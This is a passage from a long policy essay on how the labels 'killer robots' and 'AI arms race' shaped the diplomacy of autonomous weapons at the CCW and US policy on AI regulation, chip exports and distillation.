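Two years later, in 2023, the parties gave the group a new mandate to keep working on a possible international instrument on these weapons, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group's Dutch chair read out the wording, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and called it a "carefully crafted formula". States that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could work on the same text because the wording left open what kind of instrument it would become.

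The term "killer robots" barely caught on in Geneva, where the convention's parties have called their subject "lethal autonomous weapons systems" from the beginning. The campaign did get the subject onto an official agenda within a year of the Human Rights Watch report, which is fast for arms control. It is uncertain how much the name helped. The same organisation, with its contacts from the landmine years, might have done this using "fully autonomous weapons", and Heyns reached the Human Rights Council with a term of his own.

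### "Meaningful human control"

Diplomats did adopt another of the campaign's phrases, "meaningful human control." In 2013 Article 36, a British member group, proposed that states require such control over individual attacks. Unlike "killer robot," which describes a kind of machine, the phrase describes what a person has to do. According to Article 36, a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer recommends it, without understanding the target, does not have control.

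Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define the phrase precisely in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether an attack is lawful. The weapon should also be tested realistically and its operators trained. One could base rules on that list, though states would still argue over how much information is enough.

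Governments that would never put "killer robots" in a formal statement could use the phrase "human control". The Red Cross still used it in November 2026, in the full title of ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, however, had preferred "judgment" to "control" since its 2012 directive. The expert group's chair combined the two, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Both terms were still in use in January 2026. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes a delegation that wanted to prohibit any system that didn't allow for one or the other.

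The argument continued after the compromise. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts a 2025 exchange in which the United States objected to a new term in the draft. It wanted the text to stay with existing law, and warned of "a subjective approach" that would vary with each state's policies. Austria replied that existing law already links control to predictability, and that a new technology justified a new concept. Both sides had a point, since a vague requirement lets each army decide that it already complies, but existing law was written for weapons whose users choose the targets.

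In March 2026, Varella (2026) still presented the draft in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* as a way to uphold human control. The expert group finished in September, when its chair reported that members had adopted the text by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the text, armies should use autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control, and cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. They should also limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to shut a weapon down where feasible.

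"Responsible command and control" is a much weaker requirement than "meaningful human control", since every professional army already claims to have it. The limits on time, area and targets are more useful. They cover much of what supporters of human control wanted the term to mean in practice, so the idea probably shaped the text even where the phrase does not appear.

### Testing the name on the public

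In 2013, soon after the campaign began, Carpenter ran the most direct test of whether the phrase "killer robots" affects public opinion. She surveyed 1,000 Americans and randomly varied whether the question used that phrase or "fully autonomous weapons". The difference in answers was not statistically significant. Overall, about 55 percent opposed the weapons.

Critics of the campaign had suspected that the opposition came from the scary name. Carpenter's result counts against a large effect from the name but can't rule out a modest one. Even if the survey split people into two equal groups, their answers would have had to differ by about six points to be statistically significant. Calling crime a beast or a virus probably moves opinion by 4 to 8 points, so Carpenter could easily have missed an effect of that size. Any effect may be small because "fully autonomous weapons" is already an alarming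 description, and a person who reads that a machine will choose whom to kill may not need the word "killer".

Polls that don't use the nickname support this reading. In a 2018 Ipsos poll for the campaign, 61 percent of people across 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons systems. The poll had no comparison group, so it can't measure a framing effect, but it shows that strong opposition doesn't depend on the label.

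Public opposition to autonomous weapons depends on what else people hear. The campaign had argued that public hostility could itself make the weapons unlawful, because the law of war appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience". Horowitz responded in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). He pointed out that earlier surveys had asked Americans about the weapons without any context, and ran two experiments that provided some. Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when doing so would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that nobody should make strong claims about public opinion on a technology people barely know.

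This weakens the legal argument more than the political one. If opposition to autonomous weapons falls as soon as someone mentions a rival, it is poor evidence of a settled public conscience. In a real political debate, though, campaigners can supply context too, and people hear both sides' arguments, which Horowitz's experiments did not show them.

Kevin Young and Carpenter found in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018) that people who watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Reminding survey participants of such films did not by itself raise opposition across the sample. The first result is a correlation, and people who dislike armed machines may enjoy films in which the machines are the villains. But the two results fit the 2013 finding. If years of films have already formed people's picture of these weapons, one more mention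 in a questionnaire would add little.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, used a large American sample to test which of three objections raised by the campaign carry the most weight: accidents, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Attitudes depended strongly on whether people believed that autonomous weapons made more mistakes than weapons with human operators. There was limited evidence that concern for dignity affected attitudes. The team later compared opinion in four countries, but most of the experiments still come from the United States.

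The accident result could both help and hurt the campaign. "Killer robots" suggests a moral objection to machines that kill at all, however accurate they become. But armies are working to lower error rates, and if most people actually object to mistakes, a government with good test results could win many of them over.

### Diplomats and reporters

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed people involved in the debate and observed their meetings. Unlike a public survey, this method can show how a name affects discussion in those meetings. Science fiction gave campaigners a quick way to explain an unfamiliar subject and gave reporters a story and a picture. It also embarrassed people who needed officials to take the subject seriously, since a diplomat who raises "killer robots" with a defence ministry risks being laughed at.

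The campaign therefore used "killer robots" on placards and in press releases, and "autonomous weapons systems" and "human control" in working papers. Interviews can't measure how much each set of terms contributed, but this split helps to explain why the surveys found so little. "Killer robots" was probably most useful before anyone had formed an opinion, when an editor was deciding whether to run the story.

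### Does the name hide the software?

Critics usually complain that the label "killer robots" makes people picture a humanoid machine, perhaps decades away, and overlook software that armies already use to choose targets. The campaign encouraged this image by launching with a mock robot, and newspapers reinforced it by running stills from the *Terminator* films for years.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army disputed the account and said it did not use AI to identify militants. If Abraham's sources are right, a person formally approved every strike, so the term "killer robot" did not apply to any part of the process.

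It would probably not be an autonomous weapon under the definition governments agreed on in September 2026 either. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyses the wording, which covers weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. 日本時事新聞 reports that the text excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack decides the specific target and timing. An officer who takes 20 seconds to accept a computer's suggestion has arguably decided both.

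In another respect, the same definition may be surprisingly broad. Earlier drafts required a weapon's components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station that supplies a missile battery with data the battery can do without. The final version dropped this requirement. EJIL: Talk! points out that modern armies connect many sensors, computers and weapons, and that the sensor that finds a target and the weapon that fires at it can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the definition could cover any part of the network that can contribute to an attack without a human operator. Governments might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not usually thought of as a weapon. The chair told delegates that the new wording meant the same as the old, but EJIL: Talk! doubts this.

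The campaign replies that it never meant the name literally and has widened its work. Its website has pages on "digital dehumanisation", its term for machines that treat people as data. In November 2026 its director, Nicole van Rooijen, described "AI in the targeting cycle" as a technology already on the battlefield. Its allies have also presented a different image of the weapons. The 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, which the Future of Life Institute made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, shows swarms of palm-sized drones. Outside the campaign, days before the review conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* what an agreement would do about "algorithmic warfare". This suggests that the name has not stopped people from raising the question.

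The answer holds for the humanoid image, which drones have replaced in much of the debate, including in the wars that diplomats now cite. But "robot" also suggests a machine acting alone, and both the 2012 report and the 2026 definition draw their line at the human operator, so software that advises a hurried officer is permitted. The label probably did not cause this, because lawyers would have asked anyway whether a human makes the decision. "Meaningful human control" is much clearer on this point, because it makes the test whether the officer really exercised any control, but governments left out the strongest version of it.

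### The November 2026 conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a treaty by the end of the year. Support for negotiating had grown since September 2025, when Brazil spoke for 42 countries in calling the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026 the number was over 70, including 66 parties to the convention (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

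Seven countries, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. The United States proposed a non-binding text instead, in a paper dated November 4. American officials argued that governments could apply such a text at once and revise it as technology changed. They added that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. 日本時事新聞 set the proposals beside the mandate that the conference adopted:

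| | What the expert group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven-country proposal | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting of the parties | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting of the parties | 10 a year |

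Early in the week, a clear majority backed the proposal for a protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but he gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed. By Thursday delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain, and during the night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text on the screen was to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

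The adopted mandate goes further than the 2023 one, under which the expert group only had to collect elements for an instrument. The group must now write the instrument and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so any party can block it in 2028. The group first meets from March 1 to 5, 2027.

Reports of the outcome differ sharply in tone. Bot Mutiny summarises a *Guardian* story under the title *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), while a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), leads with agreement. The Reuters story quotes a diplomat from a country that favours new laws, who called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". That judgement seems about right. The Red Cross regretted the failure to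 agree on a clear mandate to negotiate, while the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", according to Jurist.

Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favor of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. On October 29, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that called on the convention's parties to move to negotiations. That vote did not commit any state to accepting a binding result.

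The conference's final document records that the parties could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, but it doesn't name the states that objected. Press accounts agree that Russia blocked their adoption on the first day and later held out against the word "negotiate". *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the talks continued informally to get around its veto. Jurist names Russia and the United States as the states that prevented a treaty mandate, and The Express Tribune adds Israel.

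Stanciuc cites a longer list from Politico, in which two EU diplomats said that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had all resisted binding rules. These accounts are compatible if some states disliked a treaty but were not prepared to block one. The written evidence is strongest for the United States, which submitted its own paper. In October the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against the resolution, while China abstained. The evidence for Britain, South Korea and Turkey is the two diplomats' account. Japan's position is at least consistent with that account, since its government told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones.

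Løvold writes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. Russia did, on the main point. The United States got the number of meeting days it proposed, but it had asked for a five-year process ending in a non-binding text. It accepted two years and left open the possibility of a protocol.

### Attention and a forum, but no consent

The name has clearly won attention. Both Reuters and the Associated Press used it in their headlines about the conference, 13 years after the campaign began. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), which carried the AP story, adds the newer term "AI" to the phrase. It also reports activists' claim that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. The talks get unusually heavy coverage for a diplomatic process that produces so little. The label is a likely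 reason, since editors rarely have room in a headline for "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

It is less certain how much the name helped the campaign win a forum, because Human Rights Watch also brought experience and contacts. The name probably helped make governments respond quickly, but it had little influence on which forum they chose. That choice mattered a great deal. Many governments wanted the talks held under the convention because it includes the main military powers, but its consensus rule gives each of those powers a veto.

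The blinding laser ban had a plain descriptive name and went through the same convention under the same rule. By the time the parties adopted it, the Pentagon had already decided to give up lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because armies want them. In October 2026, weeks before the conference, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. American votes at the UN also changed while the label stayed the same. In 2023 the United States supported the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which was much milder, and in 2026 it opposed the call for negotiations. A change of government and growing military interest explain that shift better than the label does.

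Some observers and former military officials think that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention and its consensus rule, according to The Express Tribune. Løvold thinks that states serious about rules will have to go elsewhere, as the landmine campaigners did in the 1990s when they got too little from the same convention. The campaigners got their treaty within about a year, and more than 160 states eventually joined, though the United States, Russia and China have not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a war with Russia and wanted to have mines available.

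## "AI arms race" and US policy on China and regulation

Opponents of autonomous weapons helped spread another label, "AI arms race", which other people soon used to argue for building AI faster. In 2015 AI and robotics researchers urged governments in an open letter to prevent "a global AI arms race". By 2021, as Paul Scharre noted in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), people who wanted more military AI used the phrase as readily as people who wanted less. In Washington the label now usually refers to China, and officials often shorten it to "AI race", which covers weapons, chips, exports and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most mental tasks. Both labels imply that the solution is to go faster than the other side.

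### Whether AI fits the definition

Political scientists use "arms race" more strictly than headline writers do. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* starts from a 1979 definition by Michael Wallace, which requires two or more rival states to raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and to do so in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. The paper concludes that military spending on AI was far too small to qualify. The Pentagon requested roughly $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That growth of about 31 percent a year would easily count as abnormal for a whole military budget, but the 2024 request for AI was only about 0.2 percent of the Pentagon's total request.

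Heather Roff raised a more basic objection in a 2019 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article subtitled "The AI 'arms race' isn't one". She argued that AI is many technologies, and most of their uses are probably not military, so comparing it to nuclear weapons misleads people about what the competition is over. The Bulletin called the race framing inaccurate and potentially dangerous.

James Lewis, who had tried for years to retire "cyber Pearl Harbor", also dislikes the label "AI arms race". Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, he points out that governments in earlier arms races could count battleships or missiles to see who was ahead. There is no agreed measure of national strength in AI, so selective statistics can show either the United States or China winning. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) kept the phrase but made it plural, predicting many races among many countries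 because AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon.

Lewis's point about measurement has held up well, but his description of AI as a software tool "not easily made lethal" has not. OpenAI's models have since taken over a hardened simulated company network without human help, and the Pentagon has set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Scharre's spending test describes conditions in 2021 and could give a different result in a few years.

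A real arms race can start from a mistaken belief that a rival is ahead. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American experts believed that the Soviet Union led in intercontinental missiles and might blackmail the world or strike first, so they pushed for a crash programme. A secret intelligence estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four missiles, against about forty American ones. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but officials sidelined their views. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the crash programme hastened the development of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. They call this "suboptimal arming", political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a buildup that poorly matches a state's security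 environment.

The buildup continued after the correction, and the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Still, the missile gap was a claim about missile numbers, which satellites and spies could eventually refute. The claim that America is in an AI race with China is much harder to refute, for the reason Lewis gives. Belfield and Ruhl also concede that a sprint can be reasonable even if it later proves unnecessary. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb could not have known that Hitler had decided in June 1942 against a sprint of his own.

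### From a Chinese plan to "Winning the Race"

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin said that the nation that led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". According to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), his view soon became commonplace in the world's capitals.

Companies began using the idea almost immediately. Transformer recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a crash programme to build AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to senators after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.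 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official who wanted more money for AI, was more cautious that year, saying that there might be an arms race "but we're not yet in it". In late 2019 the presidential candidate Andrew Yang told a television audience that the United States might already be losing an AI arms race, a claim that Foreign Policy (2019) disputed.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, gave the idea official standing. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and several of its members came from the industry. Its final report in 2021 called for more federal research money, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. Congress and the Biden administration followed some of this advice closely, but the Pentagon's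 AI budget request had little more than doubled by 2024.

The label outlasted the change of president in January 2025, but its meaning shifted. Several of Biden's advisers believed that AGI was near and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance, so to them winning meant slowing China down. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant the world would run on American technology rather than Chinese. In July 2025 the White House published its national AI strategy, the AI Action Plan, under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan opens by declaring that America is racing for "global dominance" in AI, and it calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more government purchasing, especially by the Pentagon.

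When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Alignment here means getting a system to pursue the goals its users intend. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that the United States set strict safety limits for nuclear power during an actual arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had helped to build the atomic bomb, recommended that nuclear power expose people to an annual risk of death of no more than about 1 in 10,000, and aim for a far lower figure. The comparison shows that a country can compete and keep safety standards, although Starr was writing about civilian power stations, which were not needed to deter the Soviet Union.

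### Counting the frame in the news

CSET's first count covered three publications. For a larger count in *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million English-language articles published from 2012 to 2020 by 325 US news and press-release sources. They based their search patterns on a sample of 10,000 articles that they had annotated by hand. An article counted towards the competition frame if it mentioned AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik". They counted three other frames in similar ways. Of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, 3,207 used at least one of the four frames.

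| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year the share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

The competition framing was the most common by a wide margin, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. General outlets seemed to settle on it, while specialist ones such as *Foreign Affairs* came to use a more varied mix. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that a hardening of expert opinion between 2012 and 2015 may have spread to everyone else, but yearly counts can't show who influenced whom.

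The counts probably overstate talk about China in one respect. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 uses of the competition frame (30 percent), and many of these releases were presumably about companies competing for customers. The counts are also too low in other respects. When the team checked 250 of the articles in which the search had found no frame, six (2.4 percent) contained one. If that rate holds across all such articles, the search missed nearly as many uses as it found. The database also lacked the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*, and the count stops in 2020, before the label began to matter most in policy.

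Who uses the frame to call for change is more informative than how often it appears. In its first count, CSET found that the Americans who did this most often were from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, compared 300,000 words of political, academic, industry and public talk about AI in Britain, the EU and the United States. Industry speakers always presented AI as a race along a journey and used the same logic, while advocates and academics switched between frames. Entman's account suggests that consistent use helps a frame gain influence, since a rival frame that nobody repeats is easy to ignore, but consistency does not prove influence.

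### How talk of a race could start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the dangers of racing from the dangers of talking about a race. Either could make conflict more likely or lead developers to cut corners on safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", which could become true because governments act on it.

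Suppose two countries, A and B, must each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or to show restraint by taking time to make AI safe. In each pair of numbers, the first is the value of the result to country A and the second is its value to country B.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both restrain. But a country that restrains while its rival races gets nothing, so the right choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better when p is greater than two-thirds.

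If A thinks B is 75 percent likely to restrain, restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so A restrains. Suppose A's officials then hear for several years that B is racing, and their estimate falls to 60 percent. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A races, even though neither B's behavior nor A's preferences have changed. When B sees A racing, B has good reason to race too, and A's officials will feel that they were right.

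Talk of a race can also change how much people think winning is worth. If A comes to believe that racing alone would bring permanent dominance, worth 5 instead of 3, then racing is better whatever B does, and reassurance from B no longer helps. Katzke and Futerman (2025) reject this view in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that if superintelligence gave a decisive military advantage, a race for it would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the systems and of damage to liberal democracy. They see a problem of trust, as in the table. Katja Grace goes further in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), and doubts that going fast is good for a country even on selfish grounds. If racing together is worth −1, because nobody can control what they build, restraint is better whatever the rival does.

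The three versions have the same players and the same choices, so hawks and critics disagree mostly about two of the numbers. The example leaves out a lot, including that governments watch each other and adjust gradually, and that dozens of private companies do most of the racing.

The record since 2017 gives only partial support to the argument that race talk is self-fulfilling. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found that Beijing was promoting the use of AI across the economy rather than racing to AGI, and showed no sign of a large state project to build it. Transformer reports that China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and that the five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore paths towards it. These findings weaken the claim that America is in a race to AGI with the Chinese state, but they also suggest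 that years of American race talk had not provoked the race that critics feared.

The effect on cooperation and chips is easier to see. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the New America think tank, was in Shanghai when the White House released *Winning the Race*. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the document's first line had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and Chinese retaliation as a snowball, in which each side's measures give the other a reason for more.

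### State laws and the 2026 order on model review

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The head of a technology trade group called this form of preemption "important in the race against China". Arbel and Tokson report that a lobbyist said separate state rules would slow the country down, and that advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Meta funded the American Edge Project, one of the groups behind such advertising. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

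The race label therefore failed a clear test, much as "cyber Pearl Harbor" did in 2012. Republican senators and governors who wanted to keep their states' laws, such as those on children's safety, did not think competition with China justified giving them up. Companies that operate nationwide in any industry prefer one rule to fifty, so AI companies would have lobbied for preemption without the label. The competition argument was also weak on its merits, because China regulates AI too. Since 2023, companies there have had to register chatbots with the government before offering them to the public.

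Trump then acted without Congress, as Obama had done on cybersecurity after his bill failed. In December 2025 he signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The stated justification was "a race with adversaries for supremacy". An executive order can't repeal state laws, and this one gave the administration less than the companies had wanted from Congress.

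A second dispute concerned the federal government's own rules. On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an order creating a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced models before their release. Lawfare reports that he called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already in the air. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026), he told reporters "We're leading China" and said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Trump himself gave the race as his reason, but Kahn's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks and Zuckerberg had also lobbied him not to sign. The race label may therefore have been mainly how their case was presented to the public.

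Twelve days later, the White House released a version of the order. It allows the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Fortune (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear how far it differed from the version Trump had rejected. The lead over China had not changed in those twelve days, and worry about it may have delayed the order but did not stop it.

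### Chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Earlier policy had aimed only to stay a generation or two ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the change to 2021 and 2022, when general concern about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to concern about China.

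The US would probably have imposed some controls without any talk of an AI race. It had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American chip technology in 2019 and 2020, mainly over telecoms security, and had pressed the Netherlands not to sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines. The idea of an AI race seems to have shaped the design of the 2022 rule, which set limits by a chip's computing performance and so targeted the training of large AI models. The policy's designers had also believed in the importance of AI for years. Transformer, citing *Wired*, traces much of the work to a few officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked for Schmidt's commission. Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the research institutes involved, so its account is unusually well placed but not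 disinterested.

Both sides of the debate over chip exports used the label, so it doesn't explain the policy that followed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that America would win by keeping chips from China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that America would win by "sharing our technologies with the world", and Sacks agreed that Chinese AI should run on American hardware. In 2025 the Trump administration moved towards allowing sales. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes that shift largely to technology companies that had reached the limit of what they could earn under the controls. But by September 2026 the chips Washington had licensed for China still weren't moving, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

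Policy then tightened again. Chinese laboratories had been renting American chips in overseas data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials spoke of a race throughout these reversals, so the explanation must lie elsewhere, in Nvidia's lobbying, divisions within the administration, and evidence that chips do constrain Chinese developers. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, a supporter of controls quoted the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek as saying that money had never been its problem but chip bans were.

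### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The wording closely follows that of Anthropic, which had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of "industrial-scale" campaigns involving more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

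Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to distillation, wherever the rival is based. Its terms restrict the use of its models to build competitors, and any business would protest if a rival copied its product through fake accounts. A breach of a company's terms is normally a matter for its lawyers, and the race label helps to explain why security agencies took up this complaint. The label also makes it more important to know how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, which is disputed. An American official told Reuters, for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

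Arbel and Tokson take the copying as evidence against the idea of a race, because if rivals can learn from each new American model, faster American development also speeds up China's. They point out that DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI showed that the approach worked. For people who accept the race frame, the same facts are a reason to guard models more closely. Both conclusions can be right, because a leader gains less from moving fast if it can't prevent copying.

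### The case for racing

A competition can matter a great deal without meeting Wallace's definition or having a finish line. The naval competition between Britain and Germany before 1914 had no finish line. Arbel and Tokson concede that American leads in stealth aircraft, and Western leads in the most advanced chipmaking machines, have lasted for decades. They think AI knowledge spreads too easily for a lead in AI to last that long. But a lead of only months could be valuable if AI improves quickly enough in that time.

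The strongest reason to race is the possibility that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that it would, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He also thought a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the dangerous moment to get safety right, which it could not do with a rival close behind. His argument relies on AI systems improving their successors, so that a small lead grows. Arbel and Tokson replied in May 2026 that returns to technology usually diminish, but their reply looks weaker now. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the research group METR calculated that a basic measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.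 The standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

Other defenders stress stability or values. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows how close a rival is and governments may miscalculate, so getting through it faster could be safer. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) thinks American officials are right to worry about military and economic advantage, but also that the leading country will shape the moral character of a technology through which people will experience much of the world.

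In a reply to Kreps in the same collection, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that the rush is already making developers cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war. He and Aschenbrenner agree that systems could become extremely powerful soon, but disagree about whether the greater danger is China getting such a system first or anyone getting one before it is safe. Someone who fears China more still has reason to protect the lead by securing models against theft and building power stations. Neither measure requires the government to drop safety tests, and a month's review would use up little of a lead of many months. Calling the competition a race obscures the difference between protecting the lead and dropping tests, because any delay in a race looks like a loss.

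### What the public prefers

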